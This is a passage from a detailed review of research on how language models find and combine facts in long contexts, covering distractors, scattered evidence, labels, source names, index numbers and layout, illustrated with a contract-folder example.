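| DeepSeek R1 | 128,000 | 81.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 1 million | 87.2 | 96.5 |

The retriever starts a new episode when a message differs enough in meaning from the last few. In a separate comparison using GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 43.4% when the retriever cut the conversation into fixed-size pieces and 55.5% when it cut at changes of subject. Searching at several levels of detail raised accuracy to 74.2%. Dividing the conversation by subject helped, probably because a rule is easier to find and apply when it is kept with the messages that explain it.

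The way Feng and colleagues built the conversations suggests that GPT-4o-mini failed because many dialogues resembled the one it needed, rather than because the conversation covered so many subjects. The dialogues that contain the evidence average about 130 tokens each and can fill up to 82% of a conversation, with unrelated public chats making up the rest. A conversation of 16,000 tokens therefore has room for the evidence for about 100 questions, and one of 128,000 tokens for about 750. If these dialogues are spread evenly over the ten areas, the number in the same area as the question rises from about 10 to about 75. Many of them state local rules and exceptions, as the right one does.

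Length, variety and the number of similar rules grew together, so SCALE-QA can't show which of them lowered accuracy. The stronger models' scores don't show this either. The evidence for 400 questions would fill only about 5% of a million tokens, so Gemini's conversation may have been mostly unrelated chat, with fewer similar rules for its length. Feng and colleagues also wrote the dialogues with help from language models, and real conversations may contain fewer rules of this kind.

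### Mixture or near-duplication

*MUDDLE* makes the most direct comparison, because it changes the variety of topics while keeping the number of documents the same and their length nearly so. It has 270 questions about long PDFs such as research papers, manuals and financial reports. Each model answered from the right document alone, then with two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages. These were either on the same topic as the right document or chosen at random, which made the context more varied. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

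| Model | Right document alone | With 2 random | With 2 on the topic | With 4 random | With 4 on the topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

On average, four random documents lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, and four on the same topic lowered it by about 4. The difference was statistically significant only for gpt-5-mini, with both context sizes combined, and Gemini did slightly better with four on-topic documents than with four random ones. The on-topic documents were also slightly longer. These results show no sign that a variety of topics does extra harm, since the random documents should then have lowered accuracy more than the on-topic ones.

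The effects are small partly because the experimenters rejected any on-topic document that shared too many words with the right one, whereas a real folder may contain five drafts of one contract. Headers also marked where each document began, so the test doesn't show what happens when unrelated documents run together.

Near-duplication therefore seems to be the main cause of lost accuracy, with topic variety a minor cause at most. Accuracy collapsed among 30 documents on a single topic in ImpliRet, while random paragraphs helped the larger models in Levy and colleagues' experiment. Lee and colleagues found that random material can still hurt DeepSeek-R1's performance. Even so, a folder of forty contracts from the same supplier is likely to be harder than an equally long folder on forty subjects. Large mixed collections are difficult mostly because they tend to contain several documents that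 seem to answer the question.

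## Facts scattered across several places

A single clause has been enough to answer most of the questions about Orrin Glass so far. But a model needs dates from two documents to check whether the lab finished its tests before the contract ended, and it needs the end date of every contract to list those that end in 2027. If it misses one date, it can get the answer wrong.

### When every lookup has to succeed

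Suppose a question needs five facts, and a model finds each of them 95% of the time. If missing one fact doesn't change the chance of missing another, the model finds all five about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With twenty facts, it finds them all about 36% of the time.

Real lookups are probably not independent. A very long context can make all five facts harder to find, and the misses then tend to fall in the same answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, give limits that hold however the lookups are related. The model can't find all five facts more often than it finds any one of them, so the chance of finding all five is at most 95%. In the worst case, no two misses fall in the same answer, so each fact is missing from a separate 5% of the answers and only 75% contain all five. Independent lookups give 77%, which is close to this worst case,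 and a model whose misses cluster would do better.

For twenty facts, the same limits are 0 and 95%, so a test that asks for one fact at a time can't show how often a model would find all twenty. Accuracy on each fact may also fall below 95% when a model has to find several. Yi-34B became less accurate on each number when Hsieh and colleagues asked it for eight numbers instead of one.

A retriever has the same difficulty. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reports one test with questions that needed two to four facts each. The top ten search results included at least one of the required facts for 82% of questions, but all the required facts for only 19%. Models in that paper also often answered correctly while citing only one of two required facts. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that every lookup succeeded, especially for a yes-or-no question like the one about the lab's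 tests.

The question about 2027 adds another problem because the number of contracts to find is unknown. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model writing such a list in one pass has no reliable way to tell when the list is complete, so allowing a longer answer would not prevent omissions. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools while their context grows, describes a similar mistake. A model searching a catalogue for a product looked at 100 items, found none that qualified, and concluded that the product didn't exist without looking at the rest of the catalogue.

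### Losing track partway through a list

A model could leave items out of a list because it stops too early or because it loses track of what it is looking for. In *FACT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this by asking Llama-3-8B for 50 values from one context. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct value from the model's hidden states at each point in its answer. The classifiers' accuracy fell partway through the list and recovered only near the end. This suggests that the model was losing the information, although it may have stored some of it in a form the classifiers couldn't read.

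Wang and colleagues then had models search the context several times, deleting the facts they had already found before each new pass. These are the scores at 16,000 tokens:

| Model | Ten values for one key, single pass (%) | Repeated passes | 32 separate facts, single pass (%) | Repeated passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.6 | 99.2 | 72.2 | 99.9 |
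| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 100.0 |

The models could find most of the facts they had missed, but not all at once. Softmax may explain why. If ten facts match the question equally well, each can get at most a tenth of the attention, so they compete with each other much as hard distractors would. Deleting the facts already found removes that competition. Some of the gain may also come from trying again, since the comparison was with a single pass.

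The method did less for ordinary question answering. It raised the average scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, mainly on questions that require combining facts from several documents, but lowered those of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the two open models' failure to pick out the relevant text in each pass.

### Measuring how scattered the evidence is

In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) quantified how scattered evidence is. Their benchmark, LURCH, has 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, including financial reports, novels, scientific papers and chat histories. The contexts contain 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

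Two of their three measures depend on where the evidence is:

`scope = evidence tokens / all tokens`

`dispersion = non-evidence tokens between the first and last evidence / all non-evidence tokens`

A context of 100,000 tokens might contain two facts of 100 tokens each. If one starts at token 10,000 and the other at 90,000, then 79,900 of the 99,800 other tokens are between them, so dispersion is 0.80. If they start at 10,000 and 10,500, only 400 tokens are between them, so dispersion is 0.004. Scope is 0.2% in both cases.

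Adding a third fact halfway between the two distant ones leaves dispersion at 0.80, although the model now has to find facts in three places. Dispersion measures how far the evidence stretches but not how many pieces it is in. Scope rises to 0.3%, but it would rise just as much if one of the original facts were twice as long.

The third measure, reasoning depth, is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Reading a date from the contract has a depth of one. Checking whether the lab finished in time has a depth of two, because the model looks up both dates and then compares them. Finding the earliest end date among forty contracts also has a depth of two, because the forty lookups don't depend on each other.

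Some sources already marked the evidence for each answer. For the others, one model selected passages, and Qin and colleagues kept the question only if a second model answered it correctly three times from those passages alone. The evidence made up a median of 0.66% of the context. The depth figures are rougher because two models that estimated depth separately agreed on only 66% of the questions.

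Qin and colleagues gave the full contexts to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models. They then used a regression to estimate how scores varied with each property when the other properties, the source and the model stayed the same. In this table, "low" and "high" are the 25th and 75th percentiles within each source:

| Property | Score change from low to high (points) | Change from short to long context when the property is low | Change from short to long context when it is high |
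| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context length | −1.66 | – | – |
| Scope | −2.14 | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.13 | −2.01 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −1.16 | −1.82 |

All four properties are associated with lower scores, but the difference is only 1 to 2 points. Adding scope, dispersion and depth to a prediction that already used the source, the model and the length reduced its error by just 0.58%. A question's source is a much better predictor of whether a model will answer it correctly than these properties are.

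The more useful finding, in the last two columns, is that a longer context lowered performance nearly twice as much when the evidence was widely spread as when it was close together. The difference was 0.88 points (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.45), and the shape of the regression curve would account for only about 0.10 of it. The difference was about the same for scope, but for depth it was smaller and could be due to chance. The paper's abstract says that performance "degrades sharply" on dispersed evidence as contexts grow, which is strong wording for a 2-point drop.

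The gaps are larger when these properties combine. Questions in the lowest third for both scope and dispersion scored 3.6 points above the average for their source and model, while those in the highest third for both scored 2.9 points below it. Scores were lowest on questions with both high dispersion and high depth, at 8.0 points below average. But 62% of these questions came from SciTrek, a set that involves counting and comparing across scientific papers, and without SciTrek the gap shrinks to 2.3 points.

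These associations don't establish that spreading evidence out causes errors. Questions with scattered evidence may be harder for other reasons, since they are more likely to ask for a comparison than for a single passage's meaning. The length figures also don't isolate the effect of adding irrelevant text, because scope is a proportion, and a longer context with the same scope contains more evidence as well as more other text.

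### Moving the same facts apart

A direct test would keep the facts and the length the same and change only where the facts are. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, come close to this. They added ten invented facts to Honoré de Balzac's novels and filled each model's context window. In one experiment, they put all ten facts in a single paragraph and tried it at ten depths. In another, they placed the facts separately in nine patterns, some even and some concentrated near the start, middle or end. They ran both experiments with and without an instruction that ended "Don't make it up."

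Averaging their results over all depths and patterns gives these percentages of correct answers to direct questions about the facts:

| Model | Context (tokens) | One paragraph | Separate places | Separate places, with the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99 | 81 | 81 |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89 | 72 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68 | 34 | 31 |
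| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99 | 98 | 89 |

Three of the four models did clearly worse when the facts were in separate places. This may be partly because a sentence is harder to recognize or understand without the others around it. Each figure for separate places is also based on only 90 answers to the same ten questions.

Without the instruction, GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when they were spread evenly through the text, but none in one of the patterns that clustered them around the middle. These results don't fit Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's conclusion that models suffer a "distributional collapse" when evidence is dispersed.

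In that run, GPT-5 mini also got every inference question wrong and every unanswerable question right, the same score it would get by replying "not mentioned" to everything. All thirty questions were in one prompt, so the failures could all have come from the model defaulting to that reply rather than from separate failed lookups. The paper reports a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that the contrast between ten correct answers and none arose by chance, but that calculation treats the ten answers as independent trials.

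The instruction did make GPT-5 mini more cautious. With the facts in one paragraph and the context full, it avoided inventing an answer to 90% of the unanswerable questions, up from 73%. But it found only 72% of the facts, down from 89%. The instruction barely changed either figure for Gemini and Claude. Someone who adds it to a prompt about the folder should check that the model still reports the dates the folder contains.

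### Counting and comparing across documents

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) compared questions about one document with questions that require combining several, such as counts, sums and comparisons. The study tested 35 open models using 172 billion tokens. Software generated the documents from a database, so Roig knew every correct answer in advance.

At 32,000 tokens, the best models did almost as well on the combined questions as on single documents. GLM 4.5's score dropped only from 97.7% to 96.3%. Weaker models' scores dropped much more, with Qwen3 14B going from 82.8% to 43.7%.

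The gap also grew with length. These are the results for Qwen3 Coder 480B:

| Context length (tokens) | One document (%) | Several documents (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| 200,000 | 81.7 | 60.7 |

The multiplication at the start of this section predicts that a question needing several facts will always be harder, so it can't explain the first row. But the two sets of questions differ in other ways. Some single-document questions involved complicated conditions, and a model can get a comparison between two values right even if it misreads one of them. The number of facts may partly explain the drop at 200,000 tokens, because the longer contexts held more documents to count or compare.

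A model can also get a combined answer wrong by inventing a missing fact. Roig tested this with questions whose answers were not in the documents. At 32,000 tokens, the best model made up an answer 1.2% of the time and the median model about 25% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, where Roig tested only 11 models, the lowest rate was 10.3%.

An earlier study with the same method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), suggests breaking a question such as "How many contracts expire this quarter?" into one lookup per document. Software can then count the results. This avoids the long context and the problem of knowing when to stop, but it requires running the model once for every contract.

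Models often find it harder to locate and combine the relevant items than to judge each one. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) asked models for totals and trends in large collections of short texts, and most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. When the researchers wrote the correct category next to each text, so that the models only had to find and count the relevant ones, scores rose by only 1 to 11 points.

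Many of the failures in *Oolong* were missing answers rather than wrong totals. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83%. GPT-5.2 was slightly more accurate on the questions it attempted, but GPT-5 got about twice as many right overall. On 64% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its reasoning allowance before answering. On transcripts of a role-playing game, where a question could depend on dozens of details, GPT-5 scored at least 16 points lower with a keyword search tool than with the whole transcript.

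### Omissions in health records

A patient's record is more like the mixed folder than any of these tests are. It can hold thousands of notes from different departments, with findings copied from one note to the next. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) built a test from the records of 68 hospital patients in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*. It has 508 questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. A language model wrote the questions and answers, and physicians checked them. The median answer contains five facts.

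The main measure is fact recall, the share of facts in the checked answer that also appear in the model's answer. Across nine models and five ways of supplying the record, recall ranged from 0.28 to 0.78. The highest score came from Claude Opus 4.7, given as many of the most recent notes as fit in its context.

In a sample of answers to 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the models' statements. The errors were mostly omissions, which can mislead as badly as false statements. When asked about one patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed two episodes linked to alcohol but left out two later admissions in which lipase, a key enzyme, was at a normal level. A doctor reading that answer could too easily conclude that the patient's new abdominal pain was pancreatitis again.

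Recall was 0.10 to 0.20 lower when the facts came from several hospital visits than when they came from one source. Some of the oldest facts were outside the models' contexts, so the models missed some facts because they never received them. But when the researchers supplied only the latest 180,000 tokens or fewer, the gap was 0.10, slightly smaller than with fuller contexts. Questions that span visits may also require more judgement about what is relevant.

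The scores probably understate what the models can do, because doctors can reasonably disagree about which facts belong in an answer. For 87 of the questions, the researchers prepared alternative answers that doctors accepted. Scoring each response against the version it matched best raised recall by 0.12.

Average recall also doesn't show how often an answer was complete. A model that includes each of five facts 78% of the time would give a complete answer 29% of the time if the lookups were independent. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 78%.

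Selecting notes by how similar their meaning was to the question, rather than by how recent they were, gave equal or better recall with 69% fewer tokens on average. It did not help with scattered facts in particular, since the gap between questions about one source and questions about several was still 0.13. The gap widened to 0.20 when the models ran their own keyword searches.

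## Labels that say what a passage is or where it came from

Suppose someone writes "Signed supply contract, Orrin Glass" above the contract and "Negotiation email, proposed terms" above the email with the other end date. A person could then tell the two apart at a glance. The labels might also help a model, depending on what information they add, because many labels fit the wrong passages as well as the right one.

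### Four kinds of label

| Label | Example in the folder | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic label | "End dates" | Give the question a word to match |
| Entity tag | An "organization" tag around "Orrin Glass" | Link a name to a question about that type of thing |
| Source name | "Signed contract, Orrin Glass, May 2024" | Separate near-duplicates |
| Index number | "Document 14" | Provide an address |

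A topic label can supply a word that the passage lacks. If the question uses "ends" and the contract uses "terminates", the label "End dates" connects the two. But the same label fits the negotiation email and every other supplier's contract. An entity tag such as "organization" is even less specific, since it applies to every supplier.

A source name can distinguish passages that are almost identical. Two versions of a contract may differ only in one date, so they would get the same topic label and entity tags, but the source names "Draft, March" and "Signed version, May" distinguish them.

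An index number identifies one document but doesn't describe its content, so it can't help a model find the Orrin Glass clause unless the question mentions Document 14. It is more useful once the model has found something, because the model can use it to report where the date came from or to keep notes by document as it works through a list of contracts.

Any of these labels can appear as a heading, a tag or a plain line of text, and the format may have its own effects.

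### When the distractors have the label too

The attention model that explained the effect of hard distractors also gives a rough idea of what a label is worth. In the earlier example, the distractors have 1,000 times as many tokens as the gold passage, and 10% of them are hard. If the gold passage has a pull of 1, the hard distractors together have a pull of 11.42 and the filler 0.30. The gold passage's share of the attention is

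`1 / (1 + 11.42 + 0.30) = 7.9%`

Now suppose a label raises the gold passage's score by 1 and changes no other score. Relative to the gold passage, everything else becomes weaker by a factor of e, and the share becomes

`1 / (1 + 4.20 + 0.11) = 19%`

If the hard distractors have the same label and their scores also rise by 1, only the filler becomes weaker:

`1 / (1 + 11.42 + 0.11) = 8.0%`

The shared label helps very little because the filler it separates out was barely distracting the model. Gao and colleagues calculated that when 10% of the distractors are hard, those hard ones account for about 97% of the distractors' total pull. A label that separates contracts from emails about parking leaves nearly all of that pull in place.

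A label can still be useful when some distractors share it. The gold passage gets 17% of the attention if a tenth of the hard distractors have the same label, and 11% if half of them do.

These figures are only illustrative. The increase of 1 is invented, and the formula leaves out other ways a label might work, such as helping a model reject a passage it has already attended to.

### Tags in a haystack

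*Tagging-Augmented Generation* tested labels on NoLiMa, where the needle and the question share almost no words. The researchers split the haystack into chunks and wrapped each chunk in a tag for every type of thing it mentioned. For example, a chunk about the Semper Opera House would get the tag "Buildings & Landmarks".

They compared plain text with three other versions. One left the text alone and added only definitions of the tag types to the prompt. Another used generic tags from spaCy, a standard language-processing program that recognizes 18 types of entity, including people, places, dates and numbers. The last used tags based on the keywords that define the needles. Both tagged versions also included definitions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

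| Version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 250 tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 32,000 tokens | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 250 tokens | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 32,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 81.2 | 32.7 | 94.7 | 45.6 |
| Definitions only | 91.3 | 36.5 | 97.1 | 49.9 |
| Generic tags | 88.8 | 34.6 | 95.1 | 47.9 |
| Tags from the needles' keywords | 87.5 | 38.5 | 95.2 | 52.4 |

All three versions helped, but the gains were small compared with the losses as the context grew. Even with the best tags, Claude 3.7 scored 43 points lower at 32,000 tokens than at 250. The gain of up to 17% reported in the abstract is relative, and corresponds to Claude 3.5's rise of about 6 points at 32,000 tokens.

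The keyword tags may partly reveal where the answer is. Because the researchers derived the tag types from the needles, each needle should fit one of the types, while much of the surrounding text may fit none. The prompt also told the model that the answer was more likely to be in a tagged section. In the paper's example, the sentence about the opera house has its own tag, while the tag before it covers a whole stretch of dialogue, so the markup sets the needle apart. Someone who labels a folder of contracts couldn't choose tags this way, because they don't know what people will ask about it.

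More surprisingly, definitions alone beat generic tags by about 2 points at 32,000 tokens. One likely reason is that most pages of a book mention a person, a time or a number, so generic tags mark the distractors as well as the needle. They also lengthen the context and interrupt the text. However, Claude 3.7 did about a point better with generic tags at 16,000 tokens.

The definitions may have helped with something other than search. They raised Claude 3.5's score by 10 points at 250 tokens, where there was almost nothing to search through, and by only 4 points at 32,000. Perhaps reading about landmarks and their locations prompted the model to connect the opera house with Dresden. The paper doesn't make clear which definitions this version used. If they were the ones based on the needles' keywords, they also contained a hint, which made the comparison with generic tags unfair.

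Compared with definitions alone, putting the keyword tags in the text raised each model's score by about 2 points at 32,000 tokens but lowered the scores by 2 to 4 points at 250 tokens. NoLiMa has only 58 pairs of needles and questions, so one pair going from always wrong to always right would change the score by 1.7 points.

### Tags in whole novels

The researchers also used NovelQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about novels. They cut the longer novels to fit the models' context windows and dropped the questions about the missing parts, which left 1,035 questions. They had no list of needle keywords for these questions, so they used only the generic tags.

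| Model | Version | One fact (%) | Several facts (%) | Details (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Plain text | 86.9 | 48.7 | 73.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Definitions only | 86.4 | 50.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generic tags | 87.9 | 49.9 | 79.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plain text | 90.1 | 56.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Definitions only | 90.8 | 56.2 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generic tags | 91.1 | 57.0 | 81.3 |

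Most of the differences are about one percentage point. The largest are on questions about details, where generic tags helped Claude 3.5 and hurt Claude 3.7. The percentages fit a set of 214 such questions, so Claude 3.5 gained 12 correct answers and Claude 3.7 lost 6.

The abstract also reports a 2.9% gain on questions that need several facts. This is another relative figure, and it amounts to 1.4 points for Claude 3.5. It comes from the version with definitions only, so it isn't evidence that tags in the text help. (The paper's text gives the plain-text score as 48.2% instead of 48.7%, which would make the gain slightly larger.)

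The researchers warn that a language model that rewrites the text to add tags may invent tags or change the original wording. In a contract, one altered digit in a date would outweigh any benefit from the tag. A safer method is to have the model name the types that apply to each chunk and let ordinary software insert the tags.

### Tags on mixed examples

Labels can also sort examples that show a model what to do. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of two simple tasks and of a task that combined them. In one case, a star meant replacing each word with its opposite, and a hash sign meant swapping the two words, so the correct answer to "* Rich Humble #" was "Proud Poor".

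Adding examples of the simple tasks generally made models worse at the combined one. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by 7.5 points as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. Further tests suggested that the models matched a question to the examples mostly by the symbols. Every simple example contains one of the two symbols in the combined question, so the symbols worked much like a label that hard distractors share.

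The researchers then tagged every example and the question as "simple1", "simple2" or "composite". Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested this way, by 0.1 to 11.4 points, with a median of 2.4. (The paper's text gives the range as 1 to 5 percent.) Adding simple examples still lowered accuracy, even though the tags identified which examples matched the question.

Numbering the steps seemed to help more. In this version, every example had the same three steps, with question marks for any that were missing. An example of swapping alone had question marks for Step 1 and showed the words before and after the swap as Steps 2 and 3. Numbered steps raised accuracy in 11 of 12 models compared with examples that showed the intermediate result without step numbers, with an average gain of about 7 points across all 12. These labels showed where each example fitted into the task, as well as which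 group it belonged to.

These were artificial puzzles, and the examples showed the models a procedure to imitate. Finding a date in a folder is a different task, so it may show gains of a different size.

### Source names

The attention example suggests that source names should be among the most useful labels, because they can differ even when the passages are nearly the same. Research on search systems supports this. Companies' annual filings repeat much of their wording from year to year and from firm to firm. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) added the company, year and section title to passages from such filings. Leaving out the company and year made the retriever worse at finding both the right filing and the right passage. Leaving out the section title had no effect on finding the filing and only a modest effect on finding the passage, as expected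 if many filings have a section called "Risk Factors" but only one has a given company and year.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* found that adding a paper's title to each of its passages before the search improved the final answers of all five models. Models did better with the full papers than with ten retrieved passages, and adding titles closed roughly half of that gap. The rest probably remains because passages on their own lack definitions and explanations that a title can't replace.

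In both cases, though, the names helped the retriever choose passages. To find out whether they also help the model that reads the passages, an experimenter would have to give it the same passages with and without their names.

### Labels that change what a model believes

A label can also affect how much a model relies on a passage. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two small models on 500 multiple-choice questions, each with a false statement that supported a wrong option. The label in front of the statement changed, but the statement stayed the same. The rate at which models chose that option varied by 56 to 84 percentage points across labels.

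Models often adopted a false statement labeled "Instruction:" or "Reference:", but did so much less often when it was labeled "Example:". The label made less difference when the statement looked like a passage from a document, so labels on a folder's contents may also matter less.

So labeling everything in a folder "Reference" could make the proposed date in the negotiation email more persuasive without making the right date easier to find. The label "Proposed terms, superseded" might make the proposed date less persuasive and the right one easier to find, but the experiment used general words such as "Note" and "Evidence", and it didn't test whether models can use labels to choose between two conflicting documents.

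### Naming the right document

A document's index number is useful as an address only if the model can connect it to the document's content. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Ref-Long*, tested this with numbered documents of about 1,000 tokens each, made from Paul Graham's essays. They inserted five sentences into every document, each saying that a little penguin had counted some number of stars. The model had to list every document that contained a given number. The hardest version used only 20 possible numbers, so each appeared in several documents.

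The table gives the percentage of lists that were entirely correct. It also shows the results when the prompt described a method people had used, which was to keep a running record of each number and the documents it appeared in.

| Model | 8 documents | 16 documents | 24 documents | 24 documents, with the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 43 | 19 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
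| Llama-3.1-70B | 61 | 13 | 4 | 1 |

On a sample of 50 tasks with 24 documents, two PhD students got 92% of the lists right, taking about two minutes for each. GPT-4o got 14% and o1 got none.

The scores understate accuracy on individual documents, because one mistake makes a whole list wrong. If mistakes were independent, 93% accuracy on each of 24 documents would make only about 18% of lists correct. But long lists can't be the only problem. In an easier version, each document had one such sentence and there were 100 possible numbers, so the right answer was usually a single document. Llama-3.1-8B still got 59% right with 8 documents and 13% with 24. After training on 500 similar tasks, it got 50% and 45%, respectively.

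The kind of mistake also depended on what the models were looking for. When GPT-4o got a list of penguin documents wrong, it had usually just left some out. In another set of tasks, it had to find news articles that made a particular point, and in about half of its wrong lists the only error was extra documents. Someone who asks which documents mention an early end to the Orrin Glass contract may therefore get a list that includes documents about something similar.

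All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Every document in *Ref-Long* had a number, so the results show that models can fail to use numbers, but not whether the numbers helped.

### Where to put a number

In *LOFT*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repeating a passage's identifying number after its text. They filled a context of 128,000 tokens with hundreds of passages, each with a number and usually a title. Some tasks asked for the numbers of the relevant passages and others asked for an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score over 11 sets of questions was 0.64 out of 1 with the repeated number and 0.59 without it.

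A likely explanation is that tokens can attend only to earlier text, so only the number at the end of a passage can carry information about the passage's contents. Most of the drop came from questions that need several passages. On one set of these, the score for finding the right passages fell from 0.49 to 0.36, while on a set of ordinary search questions it stayed at 1.00. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also puts a code before and after each document.

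Replacing the ordered numbers with random letters and digits lowered the average to 0.61. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how models split numbers into tokens. The effect is small, and on two sets of questions the random codes did slightly better.

They also tried removing the text and leaving only titles and numbers, to check whether Gemini was answering from memory. On the nine sets with titles, the average score fell from 0.60 to 0.30. Even so, Gemini picked the right passage for 91% of the questions from Natural Questions. Most of the other passages in the context were random, so a title on the right subject stood out. Titles would help much less in a folder with five drafts all called "Supply agreement, Orrin Glass".

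Lee and colleagues replaced the original data sets' identifiers because they happened to reveal which passages were relevant. As with the keyword tags on NoLiMa, a label can raise a score by leaking the answer. A fair test needs labels that someone could have written before seeing the question.

### Order of mention

Models may already keep a kind of internal numbering. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", and asked what one of the people eats. Zhou measured how the hidden state of the last token before the answer changed when the question switched from one fact to another, then averaged the change over many lists.

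The average change represented a move from one place in the list to another. Zhou added it to a model's hidden state while the model answered a question about a new list of four facts, with different names and foods. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with the fact at the new place 84% of the time, even though the question still named the original person. Gemma-3-4B did so 54% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never had this effect.

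The models' hidden states tracked the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about people like Carol, the hidden state was closer to the usual state for the second fact in at least 96% of cases. In Qwen, the order of the facts also mattered much more than their distance in tokens.

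In lists of up to eight facts, the states for later positions were closer together, and the first fact was the easiest to reach, so neighbouring facts further down a list may be easier to confuse. If so, written numbers could help by giving each item a distinct token, and numbers in order would match the model's own count. The small advantage of ordered numbers in *LOFT* fits this idea, but it could have other explanations.

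Zhou's main experiments didn't include written numbers, so they can't show that numbering improves accuracy. They also used very short texts. When the facts were in short paragraphs with unrelated sentences, the added change produced the intended answer only 45% of the time in Qwen, 42% in Gemma and 14% in Llama. Zhou cites earlier work in which order became less reliable in the middle of long lists and models relied more on matching words. In a folder with hundreds of documents, the name Orrin Glass probably helps a model find the right clause more than the clause's position does.

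Numbers may be more useful when the question is about position. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that models struggle to locate the last few items in a list, and its questions include requests for the second-to-last item. If the items in a 40-item list were numbered, someone could ask for item 39 instead, and the model could look for that number without counting.

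## Headings, separators and data formats

Layout changes how the information in a passage is presented without adding to it, as a label does. The end date of the Orrin Glass contract could appear on its own line under a heading, in a table row or in the middle of a sentence. If models find the date more easily in one of these forms, ordinary software could convert the whole folder to that form without anyone having to guess what people will ask.

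### The same facts in four layouts

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this with VeyraBench, a benchmark about an invented world of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. Software generated all the facts, such as the name of a system's star or a guild's founding year, so no model could know them from training. Eliav wrote the same facts in four layouts. In the first, each entry is a section with a heading and bullet points in Markdown, a simple notation that marks headings with hash signs and bold type with asterisks. The second has the same lines without the Markdown marks. The third is prose, and the fourth has a small table for each entry.

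The contexts ranged from 34 entries, or about 2,000 tokens, to almost all of them, or about 512,000. Up to 64,000 tokens, layout made no real difference, because all five models answered 98% to 100% of direct questions correctly in every layout. Differences appeared only in longer contexts. These are the percentages of correct answers in the cases that the paper lists:

| Model | Context size (tokens) | Headed sections | Plain lines | Prose | Tables |
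| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 128,000 | 82 | 38 | 87 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 256,000 | 95 | 85 | 97 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 256,000 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 512,000 | 67 | 87 | 67 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 512,000 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 95 |

Plain lines were by far the worst layout for Haiku at 128,000 tokens and the best for Sonnet at 512,000. (Some of the paper's discussion contradicts its own table. For example, it describes tables as the worst or joint-worst layout for Sonnet at 512,000 tokens, where they came second.)

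Each percentage is based on 60 answers, three to each of 20 questions. Sonnet's 20-point gap at 512,000 tokens is 12 answers, which could come from only four questions. Gemini's scores never differ by more than four answers between layouts. Haiku got at least 26 fewer answers right with plain lines than with any other layout. That gap is harder to dismiss because it must involve at least nine of the 20 questions.

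The layouts also differ in length. Compared with plain lines, prose takes 22% more tokens, headed sections 26% and tables 37%, so the largest context had about 374,000 tokens as plain lines and 512,000 as tables. Sonnet may have done well on plain lines partly because there was less to read. Length can't be the whole reason, because tables were the longest layout and still beat headings and prose. Haiku did worst on the shortest layout, the opposite of what we would expect if shorter contexts were easier.

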